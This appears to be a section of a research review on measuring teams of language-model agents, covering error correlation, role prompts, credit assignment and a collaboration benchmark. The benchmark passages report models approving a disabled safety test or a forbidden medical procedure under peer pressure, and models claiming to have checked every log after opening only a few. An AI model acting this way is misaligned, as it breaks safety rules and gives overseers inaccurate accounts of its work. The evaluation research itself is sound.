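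### What copies share and what can differ

Copies of one model have identical weights, so they share the same knowledge, habits and blind spots. If the training text was wrong about the date of a battle, asking a second copy probably won't help. Any difference between copies has to come from how the designer sets them up or from what happens to each one during the task:

| What differs | What it can add |
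|---|---|
| Private facts or documents | Information that the other copies lack |
| Tools | Results that only one copy has seen, such as a web search |
| Earlier work on the task | Knowledge of what has already failed |
| Role | A different emphasis, drawn from the same knowledge |
| Random sampling | A different pick from the model's likely answers |

Documents, tools and earlier work bring in information from outside the model. Assigned roles and random sampling only change how a copy uses the information all the copies share, so they are less promising sources of independence.

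### A group, or one system with more computation

If five copies of a model answer the same question without exchanging messages, their answers are five draws from one distribution, much like one agent answering five times. Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated these distributions for 13 models and used them to predict the accuracy of a vote at every team size. The predictions were off by half a percentage point on average. It is hard to describe such a team as a group when its results follow so closely from one model's answers.

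Messages between agents don't necessarily change this. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested agents revising alone, which the pair's later study did not. On hard arithmetic problems that a small model solved about 10% of the time, debate between copies of the model added 16.4 points, and rereading only one's own answer added 18.2. In a placebo test, where the "peer" answers came from unrelated questions, the team's answers were about as varied as when agents revised alone. On these problems, the gain seems to come from the second attempt, not from what the other agents wrote.

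*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* goes further and compares teams to computers working in parallel. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) uses Amdahl's law, which gives the largest possible speedup when n workers can share a fraction p of the work:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Under Amdahl's law, five agents could finish a task 3.6 times faster than one if they can share 90% of the work, but only 1.2 times faster if they can share 20%. In one study, highly parallel tasks generally gained more from extra agents, as the law predicts. The predicted speedup does not depend on the agents having different opinions.

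The case for calling the team a group is that the copies have separate contexts. One copy can't use what another has read until the other sends it in a message, so facts can get lost and members can mislead each other, as in groups of people. Interaction can also produce outcomes that we wouldn't expect from a single copy's behavior. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that populations of copies can settle on an option that a single copy tends to avoid.

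Some teams of copies are better described as one system, and others as a group. A practical test is whether one agent could do the same job if it received everything the members received and had the same total budget. By that test, copies debating an exam question are one system. Copies that together read more documents than fit in one context window are a group, though they would stop being one if a larger window could hold all the documents.

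### The effective number of members

Suppose n members each estimate a quantity and the team reports the average. Each member's error has a variance of s², and any two members' errors correlate at q. The variance of the team's error is then

s² × (1 + (n − 1)q) / n

If the errors are unrelated, q is 0 and the variance is s²/n, so it keeps shrinking as the team grows. To find how many independent members would be equally precise, set the expression equal to s²/m and solve for m:

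effective number of members = n / (1 + (n − 1)q)

The formula comes from survey research, where it corrects for samples of people who resemble each other. It gives these values:

| Error correlation q | 5 members | 30 members | 100 members | Upper limit (1/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 100 | none |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

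With a correlation of q = 0.6, five copies count as 1.5 independent members and a hundred count as 1.7. Halving the correlation in a team of five increases the number of independent members more than adding 95 copies does.

The formula holds for averaged estimates. For votes it is only a guide, as the earlier example shows, in which every agent solved the easy half of the questions and had a 0.2 chance on each hard one. For copies that answer separately, the correlation between one being right and another being right is

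q = variance of the chance of success across questions / (a × (1 − a))

where a is the average accuracy, here 0.6. This gives 0.16/0.24 = 0.67, so five copies count as 1.4 members. That number is the same whether or not the wrong agents agree with each other, but the five-agent vote does worse than a single agent if they agree and better if they don't. The effective number therefore can't show whether voting helps or hurts.

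*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the share of members who are right, which shows why large votes stay unreliable. If members are right 70% of the time and q is 0.6, that share has a standard deviation across questions of at least 35 percentage points, however many members vote. The majority will therefore be wrong on many questions.

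Fortuna and Bertalanič also show that, for questions with two possible answers, the accuracy of a very large vote can differ from a single agent's by at most 2a(1 − a)(1 − q), which is 16 percentage points in the example. In their experiments, the gains from voting were on average only 11 to 21% of this limit.

### How strongly errors correlate

To measure q, an evaluator marks each agent's answer to each question as right or wrong, correlates the marks for every pair of agents, and averages the correlations. Fortuna and Bertalanič did this for copies of small models and for mixed teams. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did it for nine larger models from seven families on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events.

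| Members | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one small model, exam questions | 0.64 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Five small models from different developers, exam questions | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| Best-scoring mix of five models, exam questions | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| Nine models from seven families, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, forecasts | 0.74 to 0.82 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

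Thirty copies of one small model count as at most 1.5 independent members. Copies of the two models that reason before answering were less correlated with each other than copies of the other models (0.66 on average, compared with 0.81), and voting helped them more.

Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's choices more random, is a poor substitute for using different members. For one model, it lowered the correlation but didn't improve the vote, because the extra variety was among the wrong answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) found no significant difference across 23 models between votes by samples at one temperature and votes by samples at a range of temperatures.

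Using different models makes team members more independent, but their errors are still correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different developers, so mixing the strongest models may add less independence than mixing weaker ones.

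These figures partly reflect the tests. A tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models, and Kim and colleagues compare the models with random guessing, not with people. In forecasting, surprises alone create correlated errors. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 0.7 in the same direction. So the correlation of about 0.8 doesn't mean that shared training caused most of the models' errors. Averaging still can't remove the shared part of the errors, whatever its cause.

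Mistakes in the answer key also raise the measured correlation between different models' errors. More than a quarter of the Fermi problems had implausible reference answers, and removing those problems lowered the correlation from 0.63 to 0.41. All ten models still erred in the same direction on 19% of the remaining problems, compared with about 0.2% if each model's direction were an independent coin toss.

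By the same formula, Kohli puts the effective number for human annotators at 5.8. The comparison with models favors people because Kohli's answer key is the majority view of 100 people. A belief that most people share is therefore correct by definition, while a belief that most models share counts as an error if people disagree.

Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would reach about 94% accuracy by voting. The actual panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. Weighting the judges by reliability closed at most 11% of the gap.

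### When mixing models pays

Mixed teams help more with numerical estimates, as the Fermi problems showed. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three models from different developers estimate people's weights, the masses of small objects and the prices of products from photographs. Each task used 100 images. The median of the three models' answers was more accurate than 68% of individual guesses on average.

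Most of the improvement in accuracy came from combining different models. Sampling one model repeatedly at several temperatures added little accuracy and cost more. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so the median was closer to the true weight than a typical guess.

The 68% compares the median with individual guesses from the models, not from people. The median of three guesses can never be the furthest from the truth. If the three guessers were unbiased and their errors unrelated, the median would be the closest guess half the time and the second closest otherwise, so it would beat about two-thirds of the guesses, counting a tie with itself as half. The median can also beat most guesses and still be inaccurate. Even when the models saw the product's title, the median price was off by 45% on average.

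Mixing models is less reliable on questions with one right answer. Ferreira and colleagues had 80 teams of three different models debate for three rounds. The debates scored 88.4%, while votes over nine separate answers from each team's models scored 89.4%. Accuracy depended on the members' capability, not their differences.

### Copies that influence each other

The effective number assumes a fixed correlation between agents, but interaction can change that correlation. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's arithmetic experiment, the answers of thirty copies varied about as much as those of six independent agents when the copies revised alone, and about as much as those of 1.8 independent agents when they debated.

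Flint and colleagues studied influence in a simple game. Two copies of a model, drawn at random from a population, each choose one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy remembers its last five encounters, and no copy sees the whole population. The researchers measured how likely a model is to choose each word for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate populations of up to many thousands of copies. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words.

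A copy's individual bias is its preference before its first encounter. Interaction amplified this bias in many populations. In others, copies with almost no initial preference still settled on the same word in most runs. Populations could also overturn the bias. A single copy of Llama 3.1 prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tend to settle on "gay".

Group size matters a great deal. For GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", these are the chances that the population settles on "African":

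| Population | Chance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small population, whichever word happens to get ahead in the first few encounters tends to spread. In a large one, these chance differences average out, and the result depends on how copies respond to their memories. If copies that have seen both words equally often slightly favor one, that bias could decide the outcome over thousands of encounters.

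For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the random encounters with an equation for the share of agents in each memory state. Agreement on either word is an equilibrium of the equation. For most models and word pairs, either only one equilibrium is stable, or both are stable but the population's starting point always leads to the same one. The population size at which the outcome becomes certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

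The game has no right answer, and any agent can meet any other, so the results may not apply to a team with a real task and a fixed structure. But they show that tests of one copy, or of a team of one size, can miss how a larger population will behave. They also show that unanimity can mean little, since a thousand copies can agree because they all share a slight bias.

### What this means for balanced conversation

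When copies of a model share the same context, giving them equal turns mostly repeats one view, and more conversation adds agreement rather than information. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agreement depended mainly on the number of peers each agent heard multiplied by the number of rounds. Hearing two peers for six rounds had about the same effect as hearing four peers for three. Ferreira and colleagues followed ten mixed teams and found that accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed flat through the fifth round.

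If the copies hold different facts, each turn can add something the others could not. Equal turns are then a sensible precaution, but He and colleagues found on split-information tasks that forwarding the facts matters more than the number of turns. Turn variance is zero whether the copies hold different facts or the same ones, so it can't distinguish pooling from repetition.

Equal turns can favor one view in a mixed team. Suppose four members are copies of model A and one is model B, all equally accurate. Errors correlate at 0.9 between any two copies of A and at 0.3 between B and each copy of A. A plain average of the five answers is then equivalent to 1.4 independent members. Averaging the four A copies first, then giving A and B equal weight, is equivalent to 1.6. An evaluator measuring balance should therefore count turns per source of information, such as a model or a set of documents,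 as well as turns per agent.

### Whether role prompts create real diversity

Designers often try to make copies more independent by giving them different roles. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with 50 deliberately strange personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each of 23 models, they built teams of three whose personas ranged from nearly interchangeable to very different. Teams with nearly interchangeable personas scored 4 to 7 points lower on three benchmarks than a debate without personas. The most varied teams recovered part of the loss, but their first answers disagreed no more than those of the least varied teams. This is a harsh test of assigned roles, because personas like these are unlikely to help with tasks such as arithmetic.

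Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, used more sensible roles, such as an expert mathematician and a careful logician. They also measured how varied the agents' written answers were, on a scale where 1 means that all the texts are alike. These are the results of voting on a set of science questions:

| Team | Variety of texts | Accuracy |
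|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| One model, different roles | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, no roles | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and roles | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Assigning roles made the texts more varied than mixing models did, but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points among copies of one model. Agents can evidently word their answers differently and still make the same errors. Roles did seem to help when the models also differed, which is the best evidence here in their favor. The one-model rows are averages over three models, so part of the gain from mixing could come from stronger members outvoting weaker ones.

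Roles have a clearer effect when questions have no right answer. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, asked seven models 100 open-ended questions about subjects such as social norms and religion. A one-sentence role, such as being a schoolteacher, widened the range of opinions in every model. Adding age, income and a life story widened it little further, as did raising the temperature or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives. A short role prompt is therefore an easy way to get a broader list of viewpoints.

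A broader range doesn't necessarily lead to better work. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), teams of GPT-4.1 agents were about equally creative whether they had different personas or none. The personas made ideas more useful but less novel. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) found that personality prompts greatly changed how agents communicated. Coding results barely changed, but results in open-ended research and bargaining got much worse.

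The effect of a role can also depend on how the team communicates. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the communication structure strongly affected the variety of research proposals when the agents posed as senior researchers, but had almost no effect when they posed as first-year PhD students.

Roles reliably change what copies talk about and how they write, but the evidence that they make copies' errors less correlated is weak. A designer can check this by measuring q with and without the roles. If q isn't lower with the roles, they have not added independent members.

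### Figures to report beside a team score

A team score should come with enough information for a reader to judge how many opinions are behind it. Kohli's panel shows what this could look like:

| Figure | Kohli's panel |
|---|---|
| Team accuracy | 72.0% |
| Best member alone | 71.8% |
| Agents and distinct models | 9 agents, 9 models, 7 families |
| Average error correlation | 0.39 |
| Effective number of members | 2.2 (95% interval 2.1 to 2.3) |
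| Questions that every member got wrong | 5.1% |
| Accuracy when all members agreed | 90.9% |

The last row shows how far people can rely on the team's unanimous answers. The panel was wrong on about one in eleven of the items on which all its members agreed, whereas unanimity among nine independent judges would be almost conclusive.

The average correlation can hide differences between pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) separates panels of AI judges in which all the judges tend to fail together from those in which only a vulnerable subgroup does. For a team that includes several copies of one model, researchers should report the correlation between copies of the same model separately from the correlation between different models.

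If the agents exchange messages, the evaluator should measure the correlation both before and after the discussion. If it is low before and high after, the members influenced each other, and comparing their answers with the answer key shows whether they moved toward the truth. The report should also state which documents, tools and private facts each agent had, since these are the main source of independence among copies.

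Finally, the report should give results for more than one team size. A small pilot can replace some of the runs with larger teams. Bertalanič and Fortuna used teams of two, three and five agents to predict how varied the answers of up to thirty agents would be, with an average error of 12% or less for each of three model families. Extrapolating much further is risky, because some populations in the naming game changed their preferred outcome as they grew.

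## Scoring one agent's contribution to a team

Team accuracy and the effective number of members describe a whole team, so a designer can't use them to decide which member to keep and which to replace. The obvious test is to swap one member and run the task again. *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (2026) does this with a simulated software team, replacing one or more of its agents with weaker models. But a swap in one team measures only how a member does alongside those teammates. An agent that catches arithmetic slips, for example, is nearly useless if its teammates rarely make them.

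### Moving people between teams

In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) tested whether some people raise the performance of whichever team they join. The 255 participants first worked alone on three tasks: memorizing material, solving pattern puzzles, and finding the highest value of a hidden function with a limited number of guesses. They then did new versions of the same tasks in random groups of three, with each person joining up to four of the 343 groups.

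The score for one person takes three steps:

1. Predict each group's result on each task from its members' solo scores on that task.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual result, and average the differences over the three tasks.
3. Average these surpluses over all the groups that the person joined.

If Ann's four groups beat their predictions by 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0 standard deviations, her score is the average, 0.2. One group could beat its prediction because of any of its members or because of luck. If Ann's groups keep doing so, she is the likely cause, because random assignment gives her no better teammates than anyone else on average.

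After adjusting for skill at the task, a person one standard deviation above average as a team player raised their group's results by 0.13 standard deviations (p = 0.026). That is about 65% of the effect of the same difference in task skill. Without the adjustment, the team-player effect is 0.24, so task skill accounts for nearly half of it.

Four groups are far too few to score one person, though. If luck on each of the three tasks is unrelated to luck on the others, a rough calculation gives the individual scores a reliability of about 0.2, and reaching 0.8 would take around 70 groups per person. This low reliability may explain why the scores predicted results on a new task only weakly. Among 85 groups that solved a code-breaking puzzle, the correlation between the members' average team-player score and the group's result was 0.145, which is not significant.

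The team-player score had almost no correlation with IQ (0.05) and a weak one with the eyes test of social sensitivity (0.16). In the memory task, members usually split up the material, so they couldn't help each other memorize it. They still remembered more when their teammates scored well on the eyes test, and Weidmann and Deming suggest that such teammates get others to try harder. It's unclear whether agents have any equivalent of this effect.

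Researchers could easily run 70 teams for every model. They would also need to test each model alone on the same tasks, and a model's score would apply only when it works with teammates like those in the experiment.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, divides a team's result among its members. Each member's share is the amount the team's score rises when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the team could have assembled.

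Suppose that a team has two copies of model A, called A1 and A2, and one agent from model B. The second copy of A adds nothing to the first. These are the scores of every possible coalition, or subset of the team:

| Agents at work | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A1 | 60 |
| A2 | 60 |
| B | 50 |
| A1 and A2 | 60 |
| A1 and B | 80 |
| A2 and B | 80 |
| All three | 80 |

Three agents can join in six orders, and each column below gives the points that an agent adds on arrival:

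| Order | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| A1, B, A2 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| A2, A1, B | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| A2, B, A1 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| B, A1, A2 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| B, A2, A1 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 30 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. For larger teams, it is easier to go through the coalitions than the orders. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) give the standard formula, where n is the number of agents, S is a coalition without agent i, s is its size and v is the score:

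value of i = sum over all S of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

With three agents, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single teammate and 1/3 for the pair. A1 therefore gets 60/3 + 0/6 + 30/6 + 0/3 = 25, as before.

The values always add up to the team's score, here 80, and members that contribute identically get identical values, so duplicates split their credit. Removing one agent at a time would give neither copy any credit, because the remaining copy would still make the same contribution.

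Because the Shapley value splits credit between identical copies, it is a poor guide to whether a second copy is worth paying for. A2 gets 25 points of credit but adds nothing to a team that already has A1. Adding copies also lowers B's credit, even though the team's score stays the same. With one copy of A, model A gets 45 points and B gets 35. With two copies, model A gets 50 in total and B gets 30, and with nine copies the split is 57 to 23.

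*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that the Shapley value has this weakness when a player copies itself. The Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, avoids it when a player adds only one copy. Model A gets 45 points whether the team has one instance of it or two. But the three Banzhaf values add up to 72.5, so they no longer divide the score of 80 exactly. A simpler solution is to treat all copies with the same context as one player, then test separately how many copies are worth running.

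Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since three agents form seven coalitions and ten form 1,023, each of which needs repeated runs. Jiang and colleagues add that removing an agent changes what later agents read and write, so the reruns may be poor evidence about the original conversation. In their alternative, a language model reads a single transcript and traces the statements that led to the answer. In a three-agent medical workflow, this method cut the number of model calls by 86%, as expected when one run replaces seven, and ranked contributions much as the full calculation did (a rank correlation of 0.81). In more complex workflows, some agents that contributed little to the answer could still do a lot of damage when they failed.

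### A fixed team with a scripted teammate

Both methods need many different teams. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) instead put each model into the same small teams and create the same difficulties each time. Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight dimensions of teamwork. The tasks come from accident reports, clinical cases, negotiations, coding problems and other sources, and each has an outcome that a program can check.

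One teammate follows a script, like an actor in a psychology experiment. It has fixed lines, and language models acting as judges label each reply from the tested model to determine which line comes next. Any other teammates are live but fairly weak models. Every task has three versions:

- **Alone:** the model has all the facts and works by itself.
- **Baseline:** the model works in a team whose scripted member behaves well.
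- **Test:** the scripted member causes a problem, such as pushing for a shortcut or withholding a fact.

The takeover tasks differ slightly. The model starts the task itself in the baseline and inherits a weaker model's flawed work in the test.

A model's score counts only the tasks it can solve alone when given all the facts, because failing a calculation it can't do alone isn't evidence of how well it works in a team. Like the adjustment for skill in the experiments on people, this separates teamwork from individual ability, but it means that models are scored on different sets of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 186 tasks alone, and Gemini 4 Argon solved 230. When Wu and colleagues estimated scores on a common set, no model's rank changed by more than two places.

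### What 19 models did

Gemini 4 Argon had the top score at default settings, 76.6, with GPT-6 Astra effectively level at 76.5. The lowest was 19.1. Compared with the baseline, scores fell by 20 to 47 points once a teammate created a problem. These are the averages for five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and for seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download:

| Dimension | Problem in the test | Leading | Open-weight |
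|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate hides or falsifies a result | 100 | 78 |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate pushes for a dangerous shortcut | 96 | 75 |
| Sharing and seeking information | A teammate doesn't see that a fact matters | 88 | 30 |
| Keeping the team on track | A senior teammate fixates on a minor problem | 83 | 53 |
| Taking over | A weaker model has left flawed work | 81 | 45 |
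| Taking initiative | Nobody owns an important job | 73 | 16 |
| Emotional intelligence | An upset teammate withdraws with a key fact | 45 | 9 |
| Handling conflict | A teammate demands a worse deal | 16 | 25 |

In one task that tests initiative, the model buys supplies for a university and learns from a notice that a supplier's prices will rise by 9% on Monday. A colleague on leave has an £18,640 order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders from the increase.

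The conflict scores look worse than the outcomes. Under pressure, the leading models accepted the teammate's offer in 81% of runs, but their deals achieved 95% of the best joint value on average. An agent gets half credit for standing firm without reaching the best deal and none for giving in, which helps explain why weaker models score higher. Because the score mostly measures firmness, joint value is a better measure for a designer who cares about the deal.

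### More teammates behind an unsafe request

A near-perfect score against one pushy teammate doesn't guarantee the same behavior in a larger team. Wu and colleagues kept the request and the safety rule the same and added teammates who supported the request. In a software task, they wanted to disable a required test. In a simulated hospital, they wanted a forbidden fourth attempt to insert a breathing tube. The table shows how often the model approved:

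| Model and task | 1 teammate | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, software | 22% | 43% | 48% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, software | 0% | 6% | 3% | 11% |
| GLM-5.3, hospital | 19% | 28% | 28% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, hospital | 6% | 42% | 33% | 22% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hospital | 0% | 6% | 6% | 8% |

Opus approved the software change about twice as often with four supportive teammates as with one, and the rate stayed level with more than four. With 15 neutral teammates, Opus approved it only 8% of the time, so the increase came from the teammates' agreement rather than the size of the team. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved it. Most conditions had 36 runs, too few to conclude much from the smaller differences.

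A second failure had a different cause. Each teammate submitted code with a log, and one had deleted entries to hide a forbidden edit. In 74% of runs with 16 teammates, Opus and Fable opened a few logs, missed the deletion and then made a claim about every log. They never did this in teams of four. The number of logs mattered here, since the rate was 48% with four teammates and 16 logs but zero with 16 teammates and four logs.

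### One teamwork factor or general capability

Wu and colleagues also found that one component accounts for 71% of the variance in the eight scores across 18 models. Chance could produce 35% with eight unrelated scores and 18 independent models. Seven of the dimensions correlate with each other at 0.59 or more. The eighth, handling conflict, correlates negatively with the others (−0.43 to −0.23), at least partly because of how the benchmark scores it.

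Much of this factor could be general capability. The overall score correlates at 0.92 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which summarizes how well models do at agentic tasks, coding, science and general knowledge. Counting only tasks that a model solves alone doesn't rule this out, because a stronger model may still solve those tasks more easily and be better at spotting a teammate's problem.

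Equally capable models can differ as teammates. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are within a point of each other on the capability index, but their scores as teammates differ by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The difference is probably real, though this pair is an extreme case picked from many.

A rough check using the published scores of 17 models suggests that most of the apparent teamwork factor is capability. The dimensions other than conflict correlate with each other at 0.75 on average. After subtracting the part of each score that the capability index predicts, the average falls to 0.11. It is 0.23 without the two weakest models, whose near-zero scores on several dimensions distort the fit.

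Emotional intelligence, initiative and information sharing, however, still correlate with one another after the subtraction, at 0.78 on average, or 0.59 without the two weakest models. Models also mostly fail in these three dimensions by missing the problem. Only 12 to 20% of the failures came after the model had recognized the problem, compared with 63 to 88% in the other five dimensions. There may be a narrower ability to notice what teammates need, but 17 models from nine developers are too few to establish it.

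### How far scripted partners limit the result

A script makes the comparison fair because every model faces the same provocation from its partner. The comparison also depends on the judges reading replies correctly. Two people labeled 40 messages between them and agreed with the judges on 33, which is decent but leaves room for error in borderline cases.

The bigger limitation is that a scripted teammate can't have a good idea, learn from the model or give up sooner, as a real one might. The benchmark also splits up facts that the model has in full when it works alone. Wu and colleagues point out that it therefore measures how much working in a team hurts performance, not how much it helps. A model that makes its teammates more inventive would get no credit for it.

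Some evidence suggests that artificial partners can stand in for real ones. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people each lead six randomly assigned human teams and also teams of AI agents. Leaders' scores in the two settings correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for noise, and the corrected figure was 0.69 after adjusting for the leaders' own skill at the task. But a leader's positive tone was associated with better results only in the human teams, so the emotional intelligence scores may be the least likely to carry over to people. The AI followers were also live models, which can respond more freely than scripted partners.

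*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) examines whether a model's behavior in economic games predicts how well its team does. Forty-one open-weight models played six games. In one, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each earns twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. Models that chose higher efforts also produced more accurate scientific reports when they worked in teams, even after controls for general ability.

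Wu and colleagues leave open whether their benchmark predicts a model's effect on a team better than general capability does. To find out, researchers could assign the same models at random to many live teams, estimate each model's effect as Weidmann and Deming did for people, and compare how well the benchmark and general capability predict that effect.

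## Measuring teams of people and AI

No published study appears to have extracted a collective intelligence factor from teams of people and AI, so we don't know whether such teams have one. Three analysts and an AI assistant could take the test battery that Woolley and colleagues gave to human groups, and the usual weights would turn their results into a c score. But comparing that score with those of all-human teams assumes that the battery measures the same ability in both kinds of team, which nobody seems to have tested.

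### When two kinds of team can share a scale

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two populations. Psychologists check it when they translate a questionnaire and want to compare people in two countries, for example. With a one-factor battery, the check adds an intercept to the model's equation for each task:

team's result = intercept + loading × c + part specific to the task

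If researchers set the average c of human teams to zero, the intercept is the result they expect from an average human team. They fit the equations to both populations at once, then require more and more of the numbers to match:

| Step | What must match | What a pass allows | Degrees of freedom, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tasks belong to which factor | Saying that both populations have a similar factor | 10 |
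| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing how strongly c relates to other things | 14 |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Comparing average scores | 18 |

Each requirement makes the fit a little worse. A large rise in chi-square for the four extra degrees of freedom means the requirement is false. Many researchers also reject the requirement if the CFI falls by more than 0.01.

Adding an AI member could make the measurement fail at any step. Current models can copy a text or unscramble words almost perfectly. If every mixed team gets full marks for typing, the scores don't vary, so the task can't contribute to the collective intelligence factor, c. If brainstorming came to depend on how well people direct the model, its loading could change, and it might go from a weak indicator of c to a strong one.

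Unequal intercepts are easier to overlook because the correlations can look normal. Suppose mixed teams have the same average c as human teams and do equally well on four of five tasks, but the AI raises every mixed team's typing score by three standard deviations. If the tasks correlate at 0.28, as in the first 2010 study, the average mixed team's total is 0.92 standard deviations higher than the average human team's. The average mixed team would then outrank about 82% of human teams, even though it is better only at typing.

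To test for invariance, researchers would need the raw results on every task from both kinds of team, with the same tasks and scoring. Standardizing the two samples separately would set both averages to zero and hide any difference in intercepts. Kenny's goal of 200 cases suggests about 200 teams of each kind. Researchers should randomly assign people to teams with or without AI. The mixed teams should use a variety of models, since a failure of invariance with one model might be specific to that model.

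Simulated people would make such a study much cheaper. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* used them in 1,482 sessions and found that adding relevant collaborators can lower performance if the team lacks structure. That is a useful warning for designers, but simulated people are also software, so data from them can't show whether a test works the same way for real people and AI.

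There is at least a theoretical reason to expect a similar structure. Carnegie Mellon University describes a framework for designing human-AI teams around reasoning, memory and attention, the three abilities that Kommol and colleagues found in human groups. The framework treats them as processes that people and AI systems can share. The configural step would test whether task results from mixed teams sort into those three abilities.

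### When one model does most of the work

A score can also become unreliable when it compares mixed teams only with each other. Suppose that, before the teams add AI, differences between the people in each team produce a variance of 1 in the results, and noise adds 0.25. The reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80, which is decent.

Now every team gets the same model, and it supplies 80% of each result. Its contribution is the same everywhere, so it adds nothing to the differences between teams. The people's contribution shrinks to a fifth of its former size, and its variance to 0.2² = 0.04. If the noise stays the same, then

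reliability = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.25) = 0.14

| Share of the result from the AI | Variance due to people | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

At 80%, the battery would have to be 25 times as long to restore a reliability of 0.80. A correlation of 0.52 with an outside task, like the one between c and checkers, would fall to 0.22 if the outside task stayed the same.

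The low reliability in this example means that the teams' ranking is mostly noise, but all the teams might still do excellent work. The ranking would also hide any mistake that the shared model makes in every team, because all the teams lose the same points.

Real noise probably wouldn't stay constant. The part that comes from people would shrink as their share of the work fell, while the model's random sampling would add more noise.

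Reliability rises again when teams use different models. If the models' contributions vary as much as the people's did, the model accounts for a variance of 0.64 and the people for 0.04. Reliability is then 0.73, but 94% of the real differences between teams come from the choice of model. The ACI factor has a similar problem. Researchers could separate the influence of the model from that of the people by having each group of people work with several models in turn.

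### Better than people, worse than the better partner

Most research on people working with AI compares the combination with its members. The main summary is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, who pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

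| Combination compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So the same experiments show a sizeable gain or a loss, depending on the baseline. The stricter baseline is close to the best-member standard for an assembly bonus, but it measures "people alone" by the average participant rather than the best one.

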